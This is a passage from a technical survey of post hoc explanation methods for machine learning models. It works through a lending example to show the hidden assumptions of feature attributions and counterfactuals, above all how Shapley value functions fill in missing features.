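# Hidden assumptions of post hoc explanation methods about inputs, model access and the recipient

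## What post hoc explainers compute and what they take for granted

A post hoc explanation is an account of a machine learning model's output, computed after training and without changing the model. Such explanations are needed because many models are too complicated to read. A neural network may have millions of weights, and a random forest takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees. Lenders, doctors, regulators and the people affected by a decision still want to know why the model produced a particular output. The two main kinds of post hoc explanation are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in the output. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that the model decides differently.

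The alternative to post hoc explanation is to use a model whose structure is readable, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls this the intrinsic paradigm. The post hoc paradigm rests on the belief that people can also explain models that weren't designed to be explained. Its methods still tend to have small requirements, such as a differentiable model or knowledge of the training data. Other requirements go unstated, and a reader of the finished explanation cannot see them.

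Suppose a lender records a row of features for each loan applicant, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, such as income, loan amount, monthly repayment and years in the current job. The model is a function $f$ that turns the row into a number $f(x)$, the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, so each score also yields a label, approve or refuse. One applicant scores 0.40 and is refused. A local explanation concerns that one decision, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across many applicants.

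### Methods that score features

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the score changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. It can miss a feature's contribution where the model is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although only $x$ could have raised the output to 1.

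Their remedy is integrated gradients. The explainer picks a baseline input $b$ to stand for the absence of information, moves in a straight line from $b$ to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum exactly to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. For images, the usual baseline is an all-black picture. Loan applications have no obvious baseline. The lender could use the average applicant or a row of zeros, which describes an applicant with no income who requests a loan of zero.

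LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works by imitation. It first redescribes the input as a list of parts that a person can understand, such as the words in a text, and switches random selections of them off. (For tables of numbers, a common variant adds random noise to each feature instead.) It runs $f$ on every altered input $z$ and then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the answers, choosing the coefficients that minimise

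$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $z'$ is the on-or-off description of $z$, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight fades as $z$ moves away from $x$. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the result short. Those coefficients are the explanation. The linear model is a surrogate model: a second model that people study in place of the one they want to explain.

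Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ for the value function, the rule that fixes the model's average output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

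The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ becomes known after the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random ordering, so $\phi_i$ is the average of this change over all the orders in which one could reveal the application's features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several earlier methods under this formula and called the result SHAP.

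An example with two features shows the arithmetic. Let the average score over a reference group be 0.70. This is $v$ of the empty set, called the base value. Knowing only the loan amount brings the expected score to 0.55, knowing only the monthly repayment brings it to 0.50, and knowing both gives the applicant's actual score of 0.40. The loan amount then gets half of $(0.55 - 0.70)$ plus half of $(0.40 - 0.50)$, or $-0.125$. The repayment gets $-0.175$. Together they account for the whole drop of 0.30 from the base value. The formula does not specify how to calculate the 0.55 and the 0.50, and much of the trouble with Shapley values comes from this gap.

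Permutation importance and partial dependence describe the model as a whole. Permutation importance, due to Leo Breiman in 2001, shuffles one column of the data, so that every applicant keeps their own row except for, say, somebody else's income. It then measures how much worse the predictions become. In the notation of Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, with $L$ for the prediction error, $y_i$ for the true outcome and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ for row $i$ after the shuffle of column $j$,

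$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \Big]$$

Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman proposed the same year, sets feature $j$ to one value $t$ in every row and averages the scores, $PD_j(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(x_i^{t,j})$. Repeating this for many values of $t$ gives a curve. If the score rises with $t$ for half the applicants and falls for the rest, the average can be flat, so some analysts plot a separate curve for each applicant.

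### Searching for a different decision

Counterfactual explanations do without scores for features. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the case of a refused applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement they hold the model fixed and search over inputs $c$ for one that reaches a target score $y^*$ while staying close to $x$:

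$$\arg\min_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(c) - y^*\big)^2 + d(x, c), \qquad d(x,c) = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - c_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The search gradually raises $\lambda$ until the model's output is close enough to the target. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which measures how much the feature normally varies. A £1,000 change in income therefore adds little to the distance where incomes differ widely. Summing absolute differences also favours counterfactuals that change few features. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler definition, in which the counterfactual is the nearest point to $x$ with another label. Practical search algorithms often stop at a point that has another label but is not the nearest.

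A counterfactual is a point in the space of inputs. Recourse is what a person can do in the world to get a different decision, and inferring it from a counterfactual requires assumptions about cause and effect.

### Inputs that no applicant ever submitted

Apart from the plain gradient, every method above runs the model on artificial rows, usually created by changing some features while holding others fixed. This is harmless if the features vary independently, but the features of real people seldom do.

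If a lender offers only five-year loans without interest, someone who borrows £6,000 repays £100 a month and someone who borrows £30,000 repays £500. On a chart with loan amount along the bottom and monthly repayment up the side, all the applicants lie along a diagonal, and two corners are empty. The two features are dependent, meaning that knowing one changes what to expect of the other. Changing the smaller borrower's loan amount to £30,000 but leaving the repayment at £100 a month creates a row in the empty bottom right corner. That loan would take 25 years to pay off. The row is an off-distribution input (also called "off-manifold" in the literature), a combination of feature values that the real data do not contain.

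The model still returns a score for this row, but no training example is near it, so, as Hooker and Mentch point out, the score depends mostly on how the learning algorithm happens to extrapolate. Two models, one using only the loan amount and the other using only sixty times the repayment, could give identical scores to every real applicant. In the corner, the first would score the row as a £30,000 loan and the second as a £6,000 loan. An explanation that draws on the corner therefore partly describes model behaviour that will never affect a real applicant.

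Permutation importance fills both corners by design, because shuffling a column keeps its values but breaks their pairing with the rest of the row. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model with features for sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, add retired children and people who finished school before they were born. Partial dependence also breaks the pairing when it gives everybody the same loan amount.

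For Shapley values, the assumption enters through the value function $v(S)$. The model needs a complete row, so the explainer must fill in the unknown features. It can draw them from their overall distribution (the marginal value function) or from their distribution given the known features (the conditional value function). Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional value function, then replace it with the marginal one to make the computation manageable, in a step marked "assume feature independence". *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight Shapley formulations that differ only in what they substitute for an absent feature.

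Gradients have the same problem, even though the input gradient uses only the real row. The gradient with respect to the loan amount measures the effect of a small step off the diagonal, and the data constrain the model there no better than in the corner. The two models in the example have different gradients everywhere. Integrated gradients has this problem at each point on its path, and the path may also cross regions with no data.

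Wachter and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual includes the phrase "all other variables had remained constant", and they concede that it makes "naive assumptions that variables are independent of one another". They also warn that a counterfactual has to come from a world that is possible as well as close to the actual one.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) separates combinations that are unlikely from those that a known constraint rules out. A 25-year personal loan is unlikely, but a 170-hour working week is impossible because a week has only 168 hours. The distinction matters for repairs because a sampler can preserve every correlation in the data and still produce negative incomes, or respect every hard limit and still pair large loans with tiny repayments.

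### Access to the model and its data

An explainer needs access to $f$ to run it on invented rows. At minimum, it gets only labels back. Scores give more information because, as Burger notes, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 are far apart but both turn into the same label. An explainer has black-box access if it can only submit inputs and get outputs, and white-box access if it can read the model's parameters, gradients or internal activations.

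Black-box access includes permission to query the model about any number of imaginary people. Ribeiro and colleagues measure LIME's running time with 5,000 altered inputs per explanation, whereas a refused applicant with one letter from the bank has seen only one output.

Methods that share a name can need different access to the model. An exact Shapley calculation requires $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ subsets, which is over a million at 20 features, so practitioners approximate or take shortcuts. KernelSHAP samples subsets and fits a weighted regression to the scores, which requires only black-box access. TreeSHAP gets exact values quickly by reading the splits inside a tree model, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and Deep SHAP passes quantities backwards through the layers of a neural network. The title of Wachter and colleagues' paper can also mislead,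 because the recipient of their counterfactual never has to see inside the model, but whoever runs the search needs white-box access for its gradient-based optimiser.

Some explainers also need data. Shapley values need background data, a set of rows used to fill in the unknown features, and the choice of rows determines the base value. Permutation importance also needs true outcomes, which may be incomplete. A lender, for example, knows whether applicants repaid only if it approved them.

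### What the recipient has to know

A correct set of scores is of little use if the recipient, the person who gets the explanation, cannot understand it. The features must mean something to that person, but a model may use a ratio or a code that no applicant would recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore designed LIME to explain predictions in terms of parts people can understand, even where the model uses other features, and noted that what counts as interpretable depends on the audience.

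The recipient also has to know the comparison point. Sarpong and Commey show why with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature a score of one half. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1. Both results are correct, because each explains the output relative to a different baseline. In the lender's case, a low score for income might be relative to all applicants or only to the successful ones, and a bar chart without its base value does not show which.

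The explanations these methods produce also have limited scope. LIME's coefficients describe the model near one applicant and may be wrong for the next. A negative score for income means that the applicant's present income pulled the output below the comparison point. A higher income would not necessarily raise the output, and *Explanation Navigator* (2026) singles out that inference as unsupported. Similarly, a counterfactual showing that £45,000 would have been enough for one applicant doesn't show that it would be enough for another. Wachter and colleagues also note that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part. Permutation importance is a global measure, but it describes only one particular model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) stresses that a feature that matters to one accurate model may not matter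 to another.

A recipient who knows that the model is simple can infer more from the same explanation than one who knows nothing about the model. Günther and colleagues formalize this by representing background knowledge as the set of models the recipient considers possible.

Method by method, the requirements are as follows.

| Method | Inputs it relies on | Access it needs | What the recipient has to know |
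|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | The real row, with one feature free to move alone | Gradients | The score holds for small changes at this point |
| Integrated gradients | Blends of the real row and a baseline | Gradients along the path | The baseline |
| LIME | Random variations on the real row | Scores, or labels at a loss of detail | The parts behind the coefficients and the size of the neighbourhood |
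| Shapley values | Rows that mix the applicant's values with background values | Scores and background data; tree structure for TreeSHAP | The reference group and the rule for filling in unknown features |
| Permutation importance | Real rows with one column shuffled | Scores or labels, plus data with true outcomes | It measures one model's accuracy, not a single decision |
| Partial dependence | Real rows with one feature set to a common value | Scores and data | The curve is an average and can hide opposite effects |
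| Counterfactual search | Trial points and the final changed row | Labels at least; gradients for Wachter and colleagues' search | The other features stay fixed, and other answers exist |

### Kinds of evidence

How much these assumptions matter is partly a mathematical question and partly a practical one. A proof can establish that a type of explanation supports, or cannot support, a conclusion for every model in a stated class. One counterexample disproves a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the models lenders use resemble it. Causal analysis is relevant to recourse because a diagram of what influences what can be used to work out what would happen if the applicant changed jobs or borrowed less, though the conclusion is only as reliable as the diagram.

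In controlled experiments, researchers build data or models with a known right answer, so they can measure how far an explanation is from it, but these settings are usually tidier than a bank's loan data. Only studies of people can show what recipients conclude from an explanation and whether it helps them decide better, though each study is evidence only about its own participants, screens and tasks. Software defaults, credit notices and laws show which choices developers and lenders make outside research and what they are required to disclose. These records alone cannot show whether a given notice described the model correctly.

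## Proofs about how missing features are filled in

Every Shapley score depends on how the value function $v(S)$ fills in the features outside $S$. Let $x_S$ stand for the applicant's own values of the known features and $X_{\text{rest}}$ for the remaining features of a randomly chosen person. The marginal value function is

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

It keeps the applicant's known values and copies the rest from anyone in the data. The conditional value function is

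$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

It copies the rest only from people who share the applicant's known values.

If the features are independent, then $p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S) = p(x_{\text{rest}})$. Both formulas then average the same outputs with the same weights, so they give the same Shapley scores. If the features are dependent, the scores generally differ. According to Sarpong and Commey, the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

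### Two features that are always equal

Suppose the lender of five-year loans records only two yes-or-no facts. Let $x_1 = 1$ if the loan is small and $x_2 = 1$ if the monthly repayment is small. Because every loan runs for five years, the two are always equal. Half the applicants are $(1,1)$ and half are $(0,0)$. The model uses only the loan size, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Its output for an applicant at $(1,1)$ is 1 and its average output is $\tfrac12$, so the Shapley scores must add up to the difference of $\tfrac12$.

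The two value functions differ only when the repayment alone is known. The marginal rule pairs it with a random loan and gives $\tfrac12$. The conditional rule uses only people with small repayments, all of whom have small loans, and gives 1. In the brackets below, the first difference is the change when the feature becomes known first, and the second is the change when it becomes known last.

$$\text{Marginal:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-\tfrac12)\big] = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(\tfrac12-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\big] = 0$$

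$$\text{Conditional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\big] = \tfrac14, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\big] = \tfrac14$$

The conditional scores assign half the credit to the repayment, although the model never uses it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this pair of features to prove that a feature can have a non-zero conditional score even if the model does not depend on it.

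The marginal scores have a different weakness. Give the model an extra 2 points for the input $(1,0)$, a small loan with a large repayment. No such loan exists, so the old and new models score every real applicant identically. The marginal rule nevertheless visits $(1,0)$ when it knows the loan size and picks a repayment at random:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(\{1\}) = \tfrac12 f(1,0) + \tfrac12 f(1,1) = \tfrac12\cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 2$$

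The other three values stay as they were, which gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(2-\tfrac12)+(1-\tfrac12)\big] = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(\tfrac12-\tfrac12)+(1-2)\big] = -\tfrac12$$

A small repayment now appears to count against the applicant. The conditional rule never uses $(1,0)$, so its scores remain $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$.

*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves general versions of both results. For conditional Shapley values, the average squared difference between two models' explanations never exceeds that between their predictions on real data. Marginal Shapley values have no such guarantee, because two models with identical predictions on real data can have different marginal values if mixing rows creates feature combinations outside the data.

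Problems can arise even without impossible rows. In another example from the same paper, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two readings of the same quantity, each with a small error of standard deviation $\delta$, and the model is $f = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.14, but the marginal scores are $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$, typically around 10 in size. As the readings get more accurate, the outputs shrink towards zero and the scores grow without limit.

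The guarantee for conditional values holds on average over the data, so it may not cover a single unusual applicant. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proves that changes to a model in sparsely populated regions can move conditional values at a particular input by any amount. This is because the conditional average divides by the probability of the known values. If almost nobody shares the applicant's income, the few rows that match it get all the weight.

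### The causal case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule by separating a person's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the program. In the world, a larger loan brings a larger repayment. Inside the program, changing the loan field leaves the repayment field alone, and both fields affect only the output. Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses this kind of change, in which someone sets a variable by hand instead of observing it. For the program's output $Y$,

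$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function, and computing it requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the marginal rule, which Lundberg and Lee had used only as a shortcut, was correct, and that researchers trying to "improve" it were mistaken.

This answers the question of what the program does when someone edits a field. In the modified loan example, the repayment's score of $-\tfrac12$ correctly reflects the program's response to $(1,0)$, but the argument doesn't show that anyone should care about that response.

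The numerical tests in the same paper add little, because their result was almost certain in advance. Janzing and colleagues used linear models with coefficients $\alpha_j$, on simulated data and on smartphone sensor readings, and measured how far each kind of Shapley value was from $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. The marginal values came closer. But for a linear model that expression is the marginal Shapley value, according to a formula that Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) also use in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

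Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and argues that the conditional rule is unsound. In the loan example, revealing the loan size first gives conditional scores of $(\tfrac12, 0)$, which would fit if loan size determined repayment. Revealing the repayment first gives $(0, \tfrac12)$, which would fit if repayment determined loan size. The final conditional scores $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ average these two results, even though their causal assumptions are incompatible, and Rozenfeld concludes that the rule mistakes correlation for causation.

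The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if the reader takes the scores to be causal effects. A reader can instead take a conditional score to measure how much the expected output shifts when a feature's value is learned, which involves no causal claim. Rozenfeld also regards the faults of the marginal rule as practical, due to sparse data or poor extrapolation. That seems too generous, since no amount of data would show how a model ought to score a loan that cannot exist.

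### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues propose that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data".

They tested the first half of this claim on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset up to ten of them, in that order, to the average. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they used the marginal ranking. As in the tests by Janzing and colleagues, the design favours this result, because resetting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the log odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value. The test also assumes that an applicant could change the loan amount without changing the repayment.

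In the second, more informative test, Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, plus noise. They trained a lasso, a linear model that drops most of its features. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. Part of the advantage comes from the lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the others. An elastic net shares weight among correlated features, so even its marginal values reflect the correlations better.

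Giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use can be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues trained a model without body mass index to predict death within five years, using a US health survey of 25,535 people. Conditional values still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with waist circumference and other features the model uses. An auditor could check in the same way whether a model relies on stand-ins for a protected characteristic. Marginal values would give that characteristic zero credit. They are also odd in that they credit any feature the model uses, even one that only cancels noise in another feature (a suppressor variable).

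Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, compare two settings with the same function, $f = x_1$, and the same dependence between features. In a court, $x_1$ is a previous conviction and $x_2$ is race, and the defendant should learn that the model doesn't use race. In a hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate and $x_2$ is obesity, and they want obesity to get some credit because losing weight could lower the heart rate and with it the predicted risk of a heart attack. That reason is causal, but the conditional rule uses only the correlation. If a high heart rate caused obesity, the scores would be the same, but losing weight would not lower the predicted risk.

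Their solution is to split each conditional score into a direct part and a part due to dependence. In the original loan example, the loan's $\tfrac14$ is all direct and the repayment's $\tfrac14$ is all due to dependence, which is a clearer account than either number alone. But the split brings back the problem of unreal inputs. Adding the 2 points at $(1,0)$, an input that never occurs, changes the loan's direct part to $\tfrac34$ and its dependence part to $-\tfrac12$, although the total is still $\tfrac14$.

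Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, see no good option and call the choice "a catch-22". They argue against the marginal rule using a model with an engineered feature $x_3 = x_1 x_2$. Any calculation that fixes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and draws $x_3$ at random will produce rows where $x_3 \neq x_1 x_2$.

Their objection to the conditional rule is that its scores depend on which columns count as features. Suppose a model gives 1 point to applicants who both have a job and own a home, and 0 to everyone else, and that the two facts are independent and each true of half the applicants. For someone with both, the job and the home each get $\tfrac38$. If a third column duplicates home ownership, no prediction changes, but the job's conditional score rises to $\tfrac{5}{12}$ and the two home columns get $\tfrac16$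 each, or $\tfrac13$ together. Two auditors of the same decisions could therefore report different scores for employment because one of them included a redundant housing column.

### What the repairs require

Using the conditional rule means estimating it. An exact calculation needs the distribution of the unknown features for each of the $2^d$ sets of known ones. The simplest estimate averages the model's output over the rows that match the applicant exactly on the known features. If every applicant's income, loan amount and so on are unique, the only match is the applicant, and all the features get the same score regardless of the model. Frye and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict the first one's output from incomplete rows. Yeh and colleagues proved that, on a finite dataset, the best possible fit for this second model reproduces the exact-match estimate. In practice,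 the second model's success depends on how strongly its training smooths over individual rows.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) seeks better estimates of the unknown distributions by using large models that learn from many tables. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses copulas, which describe how features depend on one another separately from how each one varies alone. Its theory covers continuous features with a joint density, which excludes yes-or-no fields such as home ownership. Better estimates cannot answer Janzing and colleagues' objection, because the repayment still gets $\tfrac14$ in the loan example, where the conditional distribution is known exactly.

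Other repairs change the value function. Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output by the density of the row, so that unlikely rows count for little:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\text{rest}})\; p(x_S, b_{\text{rest}})$$

where $b$ is a baseline. This requires a density model. They estimated the density by training a classifier to distinguish real rows from artificial ones, which took 74 seconds on a set of images, compared with 2,976 seconds for a second model of the kind Frye and colleagues proposed. The drawback is that the scores explain $f \times p$ instead of $f$. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give an example with two independent, normally distributed features and the model $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ entirely. In the version that averages over baselines, the only feature the model uses gets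 a score of zero.

Blöbaum and Minorics had also co-written the causal case for marginal values. With Taufiq, they keep that approach but restrict it to a set $Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\big]$$

This method, ManifoldShap, discards any artificial row outside $Z$. It needs a classifier to identify realistic rows, and someone has to choose how strict that classifier is. In the loan example, $Z$ contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Fixing a small repayment then leaves only small loans, so ManifoldShap gives $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, the same as the conditional rule, and credits repayment even though the model doesn't read it. When the features depend less strongly on each other, ManifoldShap keeps the marginal weights among the realistic rows. Taufiq and colleagues find it much less sensitive than conditional values to changes in the feature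 distribution.

Causal repairs need a diagram of which features influence which. Heskes and colleagues' *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) is based on what would happen to the other real-world features if someone changed the known ones. If loan size causes repayment, the loan gets $\tfrac12$ and the repayment 0, and the extra points at $(1,0)$ make no difference. If a common cause drives both features, the causal values equal the marginal ones, so the extra points do change them. A lender therefore needs to know the direction of influence, which the data alone may not reveal.

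Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues introduced, require only a partial causal order. They average over the orderings in which causes come before their effects, so a duplicate known to be an effect gets a score of zero. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) notes that the asymmetric and ordinary versions give identical expressions for marginal values. The two are identical for additive models but not in general. In the modified loan example, revealing the loan first would change the marginal scores from $(1, -\tfrac12)$ to $(\tfrac32, -1)$.

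A more modest repair is to give up separate scores for dependent features. Miroshnikov and colleagues put these features into groups and treat each group as a single player. If the groups are independent of one another, the marginal and conditional values agree. The loan and its repayment together get $\tfrac12$ in both models, but the explanation no longer distinguishes the loan from the repayment.

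| Value function | Scores in the original model | Scores after adding 2 points at (1,0) | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 and 0 | 1 and −1/2 | Background rows |
| Conditional | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 | The distribution of the unknown features given the known ones |
| ManifoldShap | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 | A classifier for realistic rows |
| Causal, if loan size causes repayment | 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 | A causal graph |
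| Causal, if a common cause drives both | 1/2 and 0 | 1 and −1/2 | A causal graph |
| Grouped | 1/2 together | 1/2 together | Groups independent of one another |

### LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence

Most of the debate has been about Shapley values, but *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, also by Frye and colleagues, describes "splicing data points together" as a problem common to model-agnostic methods. The loan example shows how it affects three other methods.

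If LIME weights all four combinations of the two features equally, its coefficients are 1 and 0 for the original model, and 2 and $-1$ after the addition at $(1,0)$. Weighting nearby inputs more heavily changes these numbers but does not remove the influence of $(1,0)$. Without the invented rows, LIME would have no definite answer, because any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit the real applicants perfectly.

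For permutation importance, suppose the true outcome equals $x_1$, so both models predict it perfectly. Shuffling the loan column raises the original model's average squared error by $\tfrac12$, and shuffling the repayment column raises it by 0. For the changed model, the increases are $\tfrac52$ and 1. Shuffling repayments only among applicants with the same loan size, and loan sizes only among those with the same repayment, would avoid unreal rows. In this example, however, it would leave the data unchanged, so both features would get an importance of zero.

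Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that partial dependence is the marginal value function with one feature known and the rest averaged out. At $x_1 = 1$, the partial dependence curve for loan size is 1 for the original model and 2 for the changed one, although neither model scores any real applicant above 1. A provider can also exploit off-distribution queries like these to produce misleading explanations.

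### Scores that mislead even when features are independent

Kumar and colleagues give a simple reason to doubt Shapley values even when features are independent. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features that each average zero, every feature has a Shapley value of exactly $f(x)/d$, even if one of them is a hundred times as large as the others.

João Marques-Silva and co-authors have developed a more radical criticism from formal logic. In Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a small decision tree has two independent yes-or-no features, and all four inputs are equally likely. It outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs $\tfrac32$ if $x_2 = 1$ and $-\tfrac12$ if $x_2 = 0$. At the input $(1,1)$, the first feature settles the output and the second makes no difference. The average output is $\tfrac34$. Knowing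 only $x_1$ gives 1, knowing only $x_2$ gives $\tfrac54$, and knowing both gives 1, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1-\tfrac34)+(1-\tfrac54)\big] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(\tfrac54-\tfrac34)+(1-1)\big] = \tfrac14$$

All the credit goes to the irrelevant feature, with none for the feature that decides the output. Because the features are independent, marginal and conditional values are the same, so switching between them cannot correct the attribution.

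In this work, a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues call Shapley scores misleading when a relevant feature gets a score of zero or an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score.

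Létoffé and colleagues address the possible objection that the tree is artificial, with only a handful of inputs and outputs, by giving examples whose features and outputs take continuous values. In one of them, the output changes smoothly enough that a small change of input can never cause a jump. They also quote a defence of SHAP that mentions discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations, and they reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. They doubt that domain experts could catch the errors by reviewing the scores, since the models are complex. The discoveries do suggest that SHAP can produce useful leads for further research, but neither they nor the researchers' purpose-built examples show how often SHAP reverses the order of two features.

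The zero score can also be defended by what a Shapley value means. It is a feature's share of the gap between the output and the average, which in the tree is $1 - \tfrac34 = \tfrac14$. Learning $x_1$ raises the expected output by $\tfrac14$ if it comes first and lowers it by $\tfrac14$ if it comes second, so the contributions cancel. The zero is therefore correct, and the mistake is to read it as "this feature didn't matter". Many scores together can support a stronger conclusion. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that a feature with a small enough aggregate score is safe to drop, provided that both the scores and their average use an artificial distribution in which all features are independent. In the tree, the first feature's scores at the four inputs are $0$, $\tfrac12$, $0$ and $-\tfrac12$. Their average size is not small, so the theorem does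 not show that the feature is safe to drop.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula and replacing the value function. Their $v(S)$ is 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient and 0 otherwise. For the tree, this gives 1 to the deciding feature and 0 to the other. The scores can never be negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top features under this method and under SHAP on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. These results show that the two definitions often disagree, but they don't show which one serves a reader better.

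Changing the value function does not solve the problem of unreal inputs either. In the original loan model, a small loan guarantees an output of 1, so the logic-based scores are 1 for the loan and 0 for the repayment. If the model instead outputs 3 for $(1,0)$, a small loan alone no longer guarantees an output of 1, and the two features get $\tfrac12$ each. For complex models, where checking every possible input would take too long, Létoffé and colleagues check sufficiency only on a sample of rows. If the sample consists of real applicants, a small repayment always comes with an output of 1 and therefore counts as sufficient. Both features then get $\tfrac12$ in both models, which again credits the repayment even though the original model never uses it.

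## Proofs about correlated features: credit for uninformative inputs and unstable rankings

In the loan example, the monthly repayment carried the same information as the loan amount, so giving it some credit was at least defensible. A model can also predict better by using a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the outcome by itself but cancels noise in another feature.

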